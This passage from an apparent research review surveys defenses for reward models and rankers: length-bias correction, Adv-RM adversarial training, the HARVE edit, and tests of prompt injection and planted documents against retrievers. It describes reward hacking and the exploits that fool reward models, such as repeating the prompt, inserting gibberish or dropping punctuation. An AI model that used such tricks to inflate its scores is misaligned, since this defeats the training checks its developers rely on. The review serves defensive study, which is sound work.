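Liu and colleagues tested the effect on policies with best-of-N and DPO but not with reinforcement learning, so Tamber and colleagues are only partly right that this work didn't test the effect on policies trained from human feedback. With DPO, the policy's length-controlled win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but its plain win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, and its responses were about 29% shorter. A method that corrects only for length reached a length-controlled rate of 48.3%, so removing the bias toward length probably accounts for most of the gain. The ties added little, since the rate was still 51.7% without them. A later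 method, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), also uses ties between responses to an unrelated prompt.

### Training an adversary

Both of those approaches require the developer to decide in advance what to guard against. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a policy to find a reward model's weaknesses. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the policy for responses that this reward model scores above average but a second one scores very low.

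According to human judges, the attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time against three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. One model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on the others, so a list of one reward model's known flaws may not help much with the next.

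The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples, each paired with an ordinary response that scored above average. They retrained the reward model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the adversary could no longer find successful attacks. Adding more examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar.

Policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps with the new reward model as with a standard one. In a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true scores, peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that quality didn't fall after the peak. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

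Disagreement between the two reward models was a good warning sign only in extreme cases. Its correlation with true quality was −0.70 for the adversary's responses but −0.05 for ordinary ones. Penalizing all disagreement during policy training would therefore mostly add noise. The method also misses any bad response that both reward models overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues compared Adv-RM with RRM and found that RRM did well but training with Adv-RM was more stable. They consider the two complementary. Neither has been compared directly with Tamber and colleagues' combination, which needs no trained adversary but covers only the manipulations its designers chose. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* extends the use of a trained adversary to models that check each step of a solution.

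*HARVE* (2026) edits a reward model's scoring layer without retraining. It uses pairs of good and deceptive responses to find directions in the network's vector for a response that are associated with reward hacking, then removes those directions from the scoring layer. If one such direction had a weight of 0.3 and a response had a value of 2 along it, the edit would lower the response's score by 0.6. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general ability.

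### What one model of each type can't show

Tamber and colleagues used the same manipulations and defenses for search and reward modeling, so they could see where a defense's side effects differ between the two. But their reranker and reward model also differ in size, model family and training data, and any of these could explain why training on inserted text had opposite side effects. A better-controlled test would build both from the same language model, and repeat this with several language models.

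In search, vulnerability to manipulation depends partly on the model. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that resistance to planted documents varied substantially between retrievers and between datasets. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rerankers with separate encoder and decoder networks strongly resisted instructions hidden in documents.

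Size alone doesn't predict robustness either. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Typos fooled the 1-billion-parameter model after an average of 198 edits, the 3-billion model after 347 and the 8-billion model after 215. Inserted sentences raised the largest model's score 2.0% of the time, compared with about 0.5% for the other two.

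Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that, without explicit safety training, larger text classifiers aren't consistently more robust than smaller ones. In their tests, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did from adversarial training, though Howe and colleagues think larger models trained this way might eventually give defenders the advantage.
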